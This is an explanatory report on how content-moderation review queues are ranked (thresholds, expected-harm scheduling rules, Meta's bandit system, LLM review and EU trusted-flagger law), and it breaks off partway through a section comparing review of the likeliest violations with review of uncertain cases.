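# Ranked review queues in content moderation: how they are ordered, how moderators use them, and how they fail

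## What is a ranked review queue, and how does an item pass through it?

A ranked review queue is a list of posts, comments, videos or edits that may break a platform's rules, ordered by software so that human reviewers get to some sooner than others. These queues are part of content moderation, the work of finding and acting on material that a site's rules or the law forbid. Users and software flag far more material than reviewers have time to look at, so the order largely determines which items get a prompt decision, which keep circulating while they wait, and which no person ever opens.

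Companies and researchers use different words for the parts of this process. In this report, an *item* is one post, comment, video or edit awaiting a decision. A *moderator* is anyone, paid or volunteer, who decides on items. A *flag* is a mark made by a user or by software to show that an item may break the rules.

### From publication to decision

Suppose someone writes in a neighbourhood Facebook group that somebody ought to "pay a visit" to a shopkeeper, and names the shopkeeper. The post could be a threat, a joke between friends, or a recommendation of the shop.

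Software checks the post as soon as it appears. Meta (2024), the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, describes most of these checks as simple because the post either clearly breaks its rulebook, the Community Standards, or clearly doesn't. People review posts when the sentiment is unclear, the language is complex or the meaning of an image depends on context. Classifiers, which are programs trained on examples of past decisions, do most of the checking. A classifier gives each item a *score*, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the item is to break a particular rule. Suppose the classifier for threats gives the shopkeeper post 0.4.

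The software then compares the score with two *thresholds* that the platform has set. It removes a post that scores above the high threshold and leaves up a post that scores below the low one, in both cases without human review. A post with a score of 0.4 falls between the two, so it enters the queue.

The other way into the queue is a user's report, such as one from a neighbour who reads the post as a threat. Meta says that when its software can analyse the reported content, it automatically takes action or takes none. Some reports therefore end without any human decision.

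Software ranks the post against everything else waiting in the queue. Its place can change as it waits, because more people may share or report it. The post is then assigned to a moderator. Meta's moderators specialise in certain policy areas and locales, so a Portuguese post about a threat needs somebody who reads Portuguese and knows the rule on threats. A large company's "queue" is therefore usually a set of queues, some with many more posts per qualified moderator than others.

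The moderator opens the post, reads what surrounds it, and removes it or leaves it up. If the author appeals, the post may return for a second review. Meta trains its technology on every decision that its moderators make. Because only reviewed posts can supply these decisions, the ranking also affects which posts become examples for training future classifiers.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

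In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10,000 posts in an hour, and 200 of them break a rule. The *base rate*, the share of all posts that break a rule, is 2%. The platform sets its upper threshold at 0.95 and its lower threshold at 0.10.

| Score | What happens | Posts | Break a rule | Break no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Software removes the post | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| From 0.10 to below 0.95 | The post enters the queue | 300 | 102 | 198 |
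| Below 0.10 | The post stays up | 9,650 | 50 | 9,600 |

The 2 harmless posts in the top row are *false positives*, meaning the software treated them as violations. The 50 violations in the bottom row are *false negatives*, meaning the software passed them as harmless. Raising the upper threshold would spare some harmless posts but give people more posts to review. Lowering the bottom threshold would catch some of the 50 missed violations, but the queue would be longer and made up mostly of harmless posts.

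Now suppose the moderators have time for only 150 of the 300 queued posts. If they pick posts at random, they can expect to find 51 of the 102 violations. If they start from the highest scores, they might find 80 in the same amount of time. This gain is the basic reason for ranking. It depends on the scores being informative, and it is easiest to predict when they are also *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of posts scored 0.3 break the rule, and likewise for other scores.

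A classifier's results depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of posts that break a rule. Suppose the same classifier runs on a platform where only 20 posts in 10,000 break a rule, and it treats violations and harmless posts just as before. Software now removes about 5 violations and still about 2 harmless posts, so the share of correct removals drops from 96% to roughly 70%. The share of violations in the queue falls further, from one in three to about one in twenty, and moderators spend most of their day confirming that nothing is wrong. The classifier still tells the two kinds of post apart as well as it did, but its old scores now overstate how likely a violation is because violations are rarer.

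Real base rates are low. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of it, and removed less than 0.1% by mistake. Its enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The same mistakes therefore made up about one in ten removals but less than one in a thousand pieces of content posted. Even a rate below 0.1% could leave many people with a grievance, since 0.1% of a hundred billion is a hundred million. Precision also doesn't measure false negatives, the violating posts that stay up, so a platform could reach 100% precision by removing only a handful of flagrant posts.

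In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two removals in ten may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that erred too often, and in certain cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, by its own count, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same months, its estimate of the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. The increase was small, and most other categories hardly changed, but it is consistent with the trade-off in the table above.

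A score doesn't measure how much a violation matters. *Severity* is the weight that a platform gives to the harm of one kind of violation relative to others. If a platform treats a threat of violence as ten times as serious as an insult, it has good reason to show its moderators a post scored 0.4 as a threat before one scored 0.8 as an insult. Platforms have to choose these weights themselves because a classifier can't derive them from the posts.

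### Moderators who receive items and moderators who choose them

At large companies, moderators are paid, and often they work for an outside firm rather than the platform. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the companies that have supplied Meta with people to review posts by hand. The software usually shows these moderators one item at a time, and the next appears after they decide. Because they can't see the queue or choose from it, they have to review items in the order given, including any mistakes in the ranking.

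In volunteer communities, by contrast, moderators choose which items to review. Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, which users run under their own rules as well as the site's. Each subreddit's moderators share a list of items that users have reported or filters have caught. They can sort the list, for instance by age or number of reports, or narrow it to one kind of item, and they can stop whenever they like. A reported item normally stays visible while it waits, but an item held by a filter stays hidden until a moderator approves it, so the delay penalizes its author even if the item is approved.

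On Wikipedia, an ordinary edit to most articles goes live at once and joins a list of recent changes, which volunteers patrol for vandalism and other damage. In many language editions, they can filter or highlight edits by a classifier's estimate of how likely each one is to be damaging. Almost any editor can undo a bad edit. Strictly speaking, the list is not a queue, since nobody has to check every edit, and unchecked edits move down as new ones arrive.

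These differences limit how far findings from one setting apply to the other. Volunteers can ignore the order, so researchers have to measure whether they follow it. Paid moderators who see one item at a time have little chance to depart from the order, so it matters more how the company computed it and how long each item had already waited. A Wikipedia patroller who filters by predicted damage also knows roughly how the classifier scored an edit before reading it, whereas a company can choose whether to show its moderators the score.

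### Why Facebook stopped letting user reports set the order

Facebook's moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, which the platform gets for free from people who have seen the item and want an answer. Meta gives two reasons for changing this. Moderators were spending too much time on items that were of low severity or plainly broke no rule, and too little on the items with the greatest potential for harm. Many of the resulting decisions were also of little use for improving the company's classifiers.

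The second reason, which is unrelated to the person who made the report, is that a moderator's decision has two uses. It settles the item under review, and it helps train software. A queue order that suits the first use may not suit the second.

Reports have other weaknesses that Meta's explanation leaves out. Someone has to see an item before reporting it, and by then some of the harm may be done. People also report what they dislike, which only partly overlaps with what the rules forbid. If all the members of a closed group enjoy the forbidden material, they may never report it.

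The change came in 2020. Until then Facebook had used machine learning mainly to flag and remove posts that blatantly broke the rules, and the posts that needed human judgement went to a workforce of roughly 15,000 moderators, as Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* recounts. From then on machine learning also sorted what those people would see. The company named three factors for the sorting, and Meta still named the same three in late 2024:

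- *Severity*: how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline.
- *Virality*: how quickly people are sharing it.
- *Likelihood of violation*: how likely it is that the content does break a rule.

Each factor makes up for something the others lack. Ranking by likelihood alone would put crude, obvious and often trivial violations at the top. Ranking by severity alone would favour anything that touched on terrorism or child abuse, including news reports and sermons against them. Virality matters because a post that a thousand people an hour are sharing will do more of its harm while it waits than one that sits unread, so reviewing it early prevents more. A score of 0.4 might put the shopkeeper post near the top on the day the whole town shares it, but far down the list if only six people ever see it. Meta names the factors but does not give their weights, and setting the weights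 involves most of the difficult choices.

User reports remained part of the system and became more important in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would rely more on them before acting on less severe violations and would keep its own searching for illegal and high-severity content. In the first quarter under the new policy, Meta acted on less content across a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of it before any user reported it. The policy is compatible with the 2020 change because a report can be required before an item is reviewed without determining how soon the review happens.

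### Language models take over part of the queue

So far, this account has assumed that a person reviews whatever software cannot settle. That has become less true at Meta since 2025, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can assess whether a written rule applies to a post.

The first use of LLMs was to shorten the queue. In May 2025 Meta disclosed that in certain circumstances LLMs were removing items from review queues when the company was "highly confident" that they broke no rule, which gave moderators more time for content more likely to violate. In the invented example, suppose a model clears 123 of the 300 queued posts, 120 of them rightly. That leaves 177 posts, of which 99 are violations, so more than half of the queue breaks a rule, and moderators have time to review 150 of the 177. But the model also cleared 3 violations that a classifier had flagged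 as suspicious. No moderator will see them unless somebody reports them again or they turn up in a sample of cleared posts that the platform checks.

In December 2025 Meta wrote that it would move to the new models over the next few years and reduce human review of tasks that were easy to automate. In March 2026 it announced publicly that it would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement and give AI systems the work "better-suited to technology", such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas like drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics (Meta, 2026). People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to the police. According to a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced moderators,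 and moves to "AI-first enforcement" only when the model has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all its tests.

The early results Meta published with the announcement are striking but hard to assess. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving up their login details, none of which any review team had caught before. A third helped cut user reports of impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Meta also said the models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. These results all come from real moderation, which is a strength, but Meta chose which tests to describe, and three successes in three policy areas don't show how well the systems perform on average.

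The rollout has moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. In mid-2026 the *Financial Times* reported on it from inside the company. According to The Decoder's article on that report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, LLMs had replaced roughly half of all requests for human review in 2025, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same proportions from the same report, but doesn't tie the first to 2025. These percentages cover only requests for human review, not the much larger volume that classifiers had long handled alone. An LLM may now review items like the shopkeeper post, which is ambiguous and scored at 0.4, in place of a moderator.

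Meta defends the change on grounds of quality and disputes that its motive is to save money. According to The Decoder, Meta's tests since March show that LLMs make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing the rules and catch 10% more actual violations. Both numbers are relative, and neither account of the report gives the base. If people were wrong in 10 removals out of 100, a 13% cut would bring that to 8.7, a real but modest improvement. The comparison also depends on which items were tested. Models that do better on average could still do worse on satire, dialect or reclaimed insults, and such posts are more likely than most to need a human reviewer.

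Employees gave the newspaper a less favorable account. One insider said that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. heise online also reports a complaint that Meta lacks adequate metrics for judging the models' performance, but Meta rejects this. The critics are unnamed, and some may have been worried about their own or their colleagues' jobs, since the shift has already led to layoffs, especially among outside contractors. The complaint about metrics still deserves the most attention, because if it is right, the 13% and 10% figures are weak evidence.

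Meta's published statistics offer only a weak check. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of June 2026, compared with "more than 90%" and "more than 87%" in the third quarter of 2025. Precision therefore did not collapse, and it probably rose on Instagram, but these figures cover all removals together and could hide a decline in the ambiguous cases. The same report credits LLMs with lowering the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from between 0.10% and 0.11% at the end of 2025 to between 0.07% and 0.08%. However, the way Meta measures prevalence may also have changed. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta said that it was starting to use AI tools to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. It also disclosed that a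 bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, but it does not say whether an LLM was involved. Any automated system can fail everywhere at once in this way, which rarely happens with a workforce of thousands.

Outside critics have largely stopped asking whether platforms should automate moderation. Early in the pandemic, Jillian C. York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the automated moderation platforms were then adopting should be temporary. York and McSherry (2026) concede in their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it is not. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asks for regular audits based on how the models actually perform, and for independent oversight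 whether people or machines do the moderating.

Automating review also reduces the supply of new training data. Meta's models learned from earlier decisions by human moderators, including, according to heise online, their decisions on appeals. As models take over more of the queue, people make fewer such decisions, and a growing share of them concern unusual, high-stakes cases. But slang and tactics keep changing in ordinary cases too. Unless Meta deliberately sends some ordinary cases to people, it will have fewer and fewer human decisions with which to check whether a model has fallen behind.

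## How is the order computed?

The simplest way to order a queue is by arrival, with the oldest item first (*first in, first out*). This needs no classifier, severity weights or forecast of how many people will see a post. LinkedIn used to order its review queues this way, with hundreds of thousands of items to review each week. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn’s Content Moderation* quotes the company on the drawbacks. Moderators spent much of their time clearing harmless posts, because a sizable share of the items broke no rule. Real violations that arrived after those posts stayed up until moderators had cleared them.

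In 2023 LinkedIn described a replacement that ranks items by probability, putting those with the highest classifier scores first. The classifiers also decide about 10% of the queued items without a person. According to the company's announcement, which Social Media Today quotes, the average time to catch a violation fell by about 60%. This is LinkedIn's own figure, it covers only feed posts and comments, and neither press account gives the time it fell from. A platform can also catch violations faster on average while letting through more harm.

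### From probability to expected harm

Suppose one moderator has three items to review and no more arrive. Each item keeps getting views at a steady rate until the moderator decides on it.

| Item | Probability of violation | Severity | Views per hour | Review time (minutes) | Expected harm per minute | Harm per minute ÷ review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
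| B | 0.3 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Expected harm per minute is the probability of a violation × severity × views per minute. It is measured in severity-weighted expected views. One view of an item with a probability of 1 and a severity of 1 counts as 1, while one view of item B, with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 10, counts as 3.

Ranking by probability gives the order A, C, B. The moderator finishes A after 0.5 minutes, C after 1.5 and B after 3.5, so the harm let through is 3 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.5 + 50 × 3.5 = 178.75. Nearly all of it comes from B, which comes last because it probably breaks no rule. If the moderator reviews B first, then A, then C, the total falls to 50 × 2 + 3 × 2.5 + 1.5 × 3.5 = 112.75.

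Ranking by probability lets through more harm here than not ranking at all. The average harm across the six orders in which the three items can arrive is about 147. But the probability ranking does very well on LinkedIn's measure, the expected time to catch a violation. That time is 1.33 minutes in the order A, C, B and 2.75 minutes in the order B, A, C, so a platform that used only this measure would choose the order that lets through nearly 60% more harm.

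The example deliberately makes the most likely violation trivial and the serious one both uncertain and widely viewed. Ranking by probability works well when severity and reach vary little between items. LinkedIn may be closer to that case than most networks, since Social Media Today expects it to see fewer incendiary posts than other apps.

The last step is to divide each item's harm per minute by its review time. This doesn't change the order of these three items, which is already B, A, C when they are sorted by harm per minute. But suppose B is a long video that takes 20 minutes to check. Reviewing B first would keep A up for an extra 20 minutes, adding 3 × 20 = 60 units of harm. Reviewing A first would keep B up for an extra half minute, adding 50 × 0.5 = 25 units. So A should go first, even though B does far more harm per minute.

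The same comparison works for any two neighbouring items in a queue. The one with more harm per minute of review time should go first, and once every neighbouring pair is in that order, no rearrangement can lower the total harm. Operations researchers call this *Smith's rule*. When new items keep arriving, they call it the *c-mu rule*, where c is the harm an item does per minute of waiting and mu is the number of such items a moderator could review per minute.

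*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah et al., 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test changes to its review queues before making them. It defines a similar quantity, *review value*, as the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the cost and effort of the review, and suggests estimating it from predicted views, severity and review time. The aim is to get as much review value as possible from a fixed supply of moderators' time.

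The ranking uses predicted views instead of current views because Facebook's queues never empty. If moderators will eventually reach every item, a low-ranked item gets extra views only while it waits, but if they will never reach some items, it may get all its remaining views. These two situations call for different forecasts, and much of the later research is about which one to use.

### How Facebook boosts a topic

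Under the 2020 change, Facebook pools user reports with the items its models find, then filters and ranks the whole collection and removes duplicates, according to VentureBeat. Meta routes items by subject and language before ranking them, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*.

In the system that Makhijani and colleagues describe, the ranking has three levels. When a moderator becomes free, the software chooses a segment, which is a group of queues that share a trait such as severity or type of content. It then chooses a queue in that segment that the moderator has the skills to review, and finally the top item in that queue. An item's score therefore determines only its position within its queue. Facebook could serve the segments in strict order or give each a percentage of the reviews. In one simulation, strict order produced more review value when moderators were scarce.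 Percentages did better when there was more capacity, because strict order left a segment full of valuable items until last.

Within a queue, engineers can use whatever formula they like. Order of arrival and Smith's rule are both on Makhijani and colleagues' list of options, as are weighted sums and machine-learning models. Their most detailed example is a queue for posts that are spreading fast. Facebook wanted people to look at most of the posts with very wide distribution, and took a special interest in three subjects: civic matters, health and COVID-19. The formula was:

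*priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)*

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are classifiers' estimates of the probability that the post is about each of the three subjects, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that the engineers choose. Suppose all three weights are 4. A post that is 90% likely to be about health has its predicted views multiplied by 3.6, so it ranks above any off-topic post with less than 3.6 times its predicted audience. A post that is 20% likely to be about health gets no boost, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1. A post about both health and an election gets only the larger of the two boosts. The formula doesn't include the probability of a violation. The purpose of the ranking is to have a moderator look at posts that millions of people are about to see and determine whether they break a rule.

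Makhijani and colleagues measured the effect by *coverage*, the share of widely distributed posts that moderators review. As they raised the weights, coverage of the three subjects went up and overall coverage went down. This trade-off is unavoidable when the number of reviews is fixed, because every post that moves up because of its subject displaces one with more predicted views. In the simulation, a weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in subject coverage with only a modest loss in overall coverage. Readers can't tell how large that loss was, because the plots use simulated data and the researchers hid the numbers on the vertical axes. Another platform would have to test a range of weights itself to find out how much overall coverage it would lose.

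Ranking by audience can give harmful posts low priority because few people are likely to see them. According to VentureBeat, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on violating posts that had stayed on Facebook, the company admitted that much of that material would have had low priority because it was unlikely to go viral. A threat against a shopkeeper that only six people read can still lead to harm if one of them acts on it.

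### One ranking from many scores: Meta's bandit

The three-item example gave each item one probability and one severity. On a real platform, the classifiers' scores for different kinds of violation don't share a scale, so a 0.8 for nudity and a 0.8 for hate speech can mean different things.

Meta at first avoided comparing violation types by giving each one its own score and a fixed amount of moderators' time. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company gave this up because violations change quickly and a fixed allocation can't keep up. If a wave of racist abuse breaks out after a football match, the hours set aside for hate speech run out while other moderators are still checking borderline swimsuit photos. People who post forbidden material also change their wording to escape detection, so the most reliable classifier one month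 may be mediocre the next.

Meta's next system used a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), for text, images, video and all types of violation. It did better than the fixed allocations, but it was less precise on any particular type of violation than a classifier built for that type. It also sent moderators too few unfamiliar items to learn about new kinds of violation in time.

Avadhanula and colleagues' system keeps all the specialised classifiers and learns how much to rely on each one. It uses a *bandit* algorithm, named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler choosing among slot machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. Similarly, Meta learns how serious an item is only when a moderator reviews it.

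The goal is to collect as much *integrity value* as possible, defined for each item as:

*integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity*

The constant partly solves the shopkeeper problem. Suppose it is 1,000. A post of severity 10 that six more people will see is then worth 10,060, while a post of severity 1 with 5,000 views to come is worth 6,000. Without the constant, they would be worth 60 and 5,000, so the order would be reversed. Meta sets the constant, and the paper does not give its value.

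To make the scores comparable, the system divides each classifier's range of scores into bins and multiplies the scores in each bin by a factor. It finds the factor by linear regression on moderators' decisions, where the outcome is the severity the moderator found, or zero if the item was harmless. For example, moderators might review ten items that the hate-speech classifier scored at 0.8 and find three violations of severity 4 and seven harmless items. The average severity is then 1.2, so the factor is 1.5 (1.2 / 0.8). They might also review ten items that the spam classifier scored at 0.95 and find nine violations of severity 1 and one harmless item. The average severity is then 0.9, so the factor is about 0.95. After rescaling, an item with a hate-speech score of 0.8 ranks above one with a spam score of 0.95.

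Avadhanula and colleagues call this calibration, but it combines matching scores to frequencies with a weighting for gravity. The rescaled score is an expected severity, which is likelihood multiplied by gravity. Each item takes the highest rescaled score that any classifier gives it, so staff can always trace a high rank to one classifier. Taking the highest score also means that an item with moderate scores from two classifiers ranks no higher than it would with only the higher of the two.

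The system explores by being optimistic about classifiers it knows little about. Before computing the scores, it raises each factor by a margin, in a method known as the *upper confidence bound*:

*margin = noise × √( log(1/δ) ÷ Σx² )*

The noise term reflects how much moderators' findings vary around the prediction. The number δ sets the confidence level, and Σx² is the sum of the squared scores of the items already reviewed in that bin. Reviewing four times as many items with similar scores halves the margin. A new classifier starts with few decisions and a wide margin, so its items rise in the queue and moderators review some of them. The margin then shrinks, and the classifier keeps its influence only if those items turned out to be serious. This method addresses uncertainty about the classifier's reliability, unlike methods that send moderators the individual items whose classification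 is least certain.

Old decisions lose weight every hour, and the system updates its factors every five minutes. Avadhanula and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the racist comments aimed at black football players after the European Championship final. Abusers were using certain emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Retraining a large classifier would have taken too long, so engineers wrote a small one that looked for those emojis in discussions of football and combined this with an estimate of the comment's sentiment. The bandit could quickly measure how well the new classifier worked, and could give it less weight once the abuse had subsided.

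The order comes from an adapted c-mu rule. All waiting items stay in a pool, and whenever a moderator becomes free, the system picks the one whose integrity value is changing fastest. An item's remaining views fall as fast as people view it, so the rule favours serious items that are drawing a large audience right now. Avadhanula and colleagues don't mention dividing by review time, so their version amounts to Smith's rule with every review assumed to take the same time.

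Meta tested the system on live queues from 9 to 20 August 2021. Moderators reviewed 963,908 items in the bandit's order and 1,184,526 in WPIE's order, across many languages and regions. With the same number of moderators, the bandit's order yielded 13% more integrity value. Matching that with WPIE would have taken about 780,000 more hours of review a year, or roughly an hour a week for each of Meta's 15,000 moderators.

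This is the best evidence on any of these ranking rules, because real moderators reviewed real items and the comparison ran side by side. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be close to zero or twice the headline figure. Integrity value also depends on Meta's own severity weights and view forecasts, which nobody outside the company can check. Meta also dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway through the trial because of world events. That is understandable, but the system was built to cope with sudden crises, and the test leaves out the markets where one was happening.

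### Why view counts break the classical rules

The c-mu rule comes with mathematical proofs that it is the best possible order, or close to it, under certain conditions. Makhijani and colleagues go through the conditions and find that Facebook meets none of them:

- The proofs assume steady arrivals and enough staff to keep up. Facebook's arrivals fluctuate, and it has more items than its moderators can review.
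- They assume that the cost of waiting follows a known, convex curve, so that each further minute costs at least as much as the one before. A post's views can surge and then stop, and nobody knows its severity until a moderator has looked at it.
- They assume that the cost rises smoothly. Views arrive one at a time, so engineers have to count them over some window, and the theory offers no guidance on how long the window should be.

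Meta still used an adapted c-mu rule, as a rule of thumb without the guarantee. The obvious alternative is to rank items by how many more views they are expected to get. This resembles another classical rule, *c-mu/theta*, in which theta is the rate at which customers give up and leave the queue, which corresponds here to people no longer looking at a post.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that both rules can fail because they ignore what the platform could learn by waiting. (The holding cost is the harm an item does while it waits.) In the paper's example, moderators can review one post per period, and two arrive: a text post and a video. The text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, 10 in all. The video does 3 units in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to do no more harm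 or to do 6 units in each of the next four periods.

Ranking by either current harm or expected remaining harm puts the new video first. Its current harm is 3 units, compared with 2 for the text post. Its expected remaining harm is 15 units, the average of 3 if it fizzles out and 27 if it takes off, compared with 10 for the text post. Under either rule, moderators review every video and no text posts, and harm on the platform totals 10 units per period.

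The platform does better if moderators wait one period before deciding whether to review a new video. They then review the video if it is spreading quickly, or a new text post if it isn't. Every video now does 3 units of harm, and half of the text posts do their full 10, for a total of 8 units per period. This cuts the harm by a fifth with no extra moderators, because nobody spends time on videos that have already stopped spreading.

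Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a general rule, *Opportunity-adjusted Remaining Cost* (OARC). It builds on a textbook problem in which a skier must decide each day whether to rent skis or buy them, without knowing how many more days of skiing there will be. Reviewing an item is like buying, because it ends the harm in exchange for a single use of the moderator's time, valued at what that time would be worth in its next best use. Leaving the item for another period is like renting. An item's rank depends on the harm it will do in this period plus the harm expected afterwards, but in each possible future, the rule caps the later harm at the value of the time needed to review the item then.

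In the example, an additional review would go to a text post and prevent 10 units of harm, so a review is worth 10. A new text post scores 2 for this period and 8 for later periods, a total of 10. A new video scores 3 for this period plus an even chance of 0 or 10 for later periods, which averages 5, so its total is 8. If the video takes off, the 24 units of harm still to come count as only 10, because the platform could prevent them with one review next period. A video that has already taken off scores 6 for this period plus the capped 10, a total of 16. So moderators should first review videos that have taken off, then new text posts, then new videos, which is the patient policy.

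Gocmen and colleagues prove that the rule is nearly optimal on a large, overloaded platform. Its excess harm over the best possible rule grows roughly with the square root of the platform's size, while total harm grows in proportion to the size, so the relative loss shrinks towards zero. The proof avoids some of the unrealistic conditions because it doesn't require enough staff or a known, convex cost. It still assumes that arrivals and staffing are steady and that the platform knows the odds of each way a post's views might develop.

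Computing the exact rule would be impractical for billions of posts, so they also offer a simpler version, called HOARC:

*priority = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped)*

With a cap of zero, the rule uses only the views in the last period and is the same as the one Meta deployed. With no cap, it is nearly the same as ranking by all predicted views, an option that appeared in the work on Facebook's simulator. Lowering the cap makes the ranking less sensitive to the small chance that a post goes viral, on the grounds that moderators can step in if it does.

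Gocmen and colleagues tested HOARC in a simulation with the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos. They set the cap at about 9.9 million views, which only 1% of the videos in their training data exceeded, and gave moderators time to review between 1% and 20% of the items. HOARC let through at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than the better of the two existing rules that use view counts. It could also match their results with 11% to 20% fewer hours of review. A reduction of a few per cent in views can correspond to that many hours because the top items account for so much of the audience, and each further hour of review prevents fewer views.

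These numbers are promising, but they come from a simulation by a team that includes two Meta employees and had funding from Meta. The view counts were real, but the researchers gave each video a random probability of breaking a rule, between 0 and 1, regardless of its popularity, so about half of the queue broke one. Each period was a day, whereas many posts do most of their harm within hours. The formula leaves out severity and review time, though a platform could add both. The improvement was smaller on simulated advertisements. An ideal version that knew each video's future views did far better than HOARC, so better forecasts might help more than a better rule, although no forecast could remove all the uncertainty about future views.

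### What the law asks of the order

In all of these systems the platform chooses the weights, but European law limits that choice in one respect. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give priority to notices from *trusted flaggers* and to decide on them "without undue delay" (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). A trusted flagger is an organisation that a national regulator has certified. According to *Trusted flaggers*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must show that they have expertise in detecting illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and submit notices carefully, accurately and objectively.

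There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU member states on 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child-protection hotlines, consumer organisations, fact-checkers and private anti-piracy firms. Trusted flagging is older than the EU law that governs it. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) cites a count of 47 voluntary schemes, including 31 run by platforms, such as YouTube's Priority Flagger Program.

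The duty covers only notices about illegal content in the flagger's certified area, so a hotline for reporting child abuse gets no priority for a complaint about counterfeit shoes. It also affects only a notice's place in the queue. Platforms remain responsible for checking whether the content is illegal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*.

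Article 22 doesn't specify how much priority trusted flaggers' notices should get, and the amount affects everything else in the queue. Suppose item C in the three-item example comes from a trusted flagger. A platform might treat the notice as evidence and raise the probability of a violation from 0.6 to 0.95. C's harm per minute would rise from 1.5 to about 2.4, and C would still come last. If the platform instead puts C first, the order becomes C, B, A, and the harm let through rises from 112.75 to 162 on the original figures, because B spreads for another minute. A separate team for such notices would avoid that delay, but its members would have less time for other items.

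The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published in May, include guidance on the technical and organisational measures that platforms should adopt to prioritise trusted flaggers' notices. In July the German digital-industry association BVDW objected that the chapter on these measures goes beyond the law. BVDW's *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026) argues that Article 22 requires an outcome but no particular technical arrangement, so each platform should be free to choose a process that suits its size and risks. BVDW is right that the article names no method and sets no deadline in hours, though the industry has an obvious interest in that reading.

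People now disagree about who should get priority as well as how much they should get. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts for signs of people-smuggling and seek trusted-flagger status. That status would give the agency's reports a legal claim to priority that ordinary users' reports don't have. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the proposal withdrawn because they say it would weaken the DSA's protections against government overreach.

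Britain regulates the order more broadly but less strictly. The regulator, Ofcom, issued codes on illegal content under the Online Safety Act in December 2024. They recommend that large services, and those with several kinds of risk, have a policy for deciding which items to review first. The policy should consider at least how widely the content is spreading, how severe the potential harm is, and how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger reported it. These factors are nearly the same as Meta's three. The codes assign no weights to them, and a trusted flagger's report counts as evidence about the item but doesn't guarantee it a place in the queue. A service may depart from the codes if it can show that it meets its duties under the Act another way.

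## Should people review the likeliest violations or the cases the model is least sure of?

Most of the harm-based formulas above rank an item higher when it is more likely to break a rule. A platform can instead use the same score to send reviewers the items the classifier is least sure about, because it is most likely to get those wrong.

If *p* is the model's score, a queue can rank items by *p* to put the likeliest violations first, or by *p*(1 − *p*) to put the cases the model is least sure of first. The value of *p*(1 − *p*) peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Items scored 0.95 and 0.05 both get 0.0475, so both end up near the bottom, whereas ranking by *p* would put the item scored 0.95 near the top.

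### What happens to a post that nobody reviews

The better strategy depends on what the platform does with the posts moderators don't reach. Suppose the scores are calibrated, all mistakes count equally, and a moderator has time to review only one of two posts, scored 0.9 and 0.5.

| If nobody reviews the post | Chance of a mistake | Post scored 0.9 | Post scored 0.5 | Review first |
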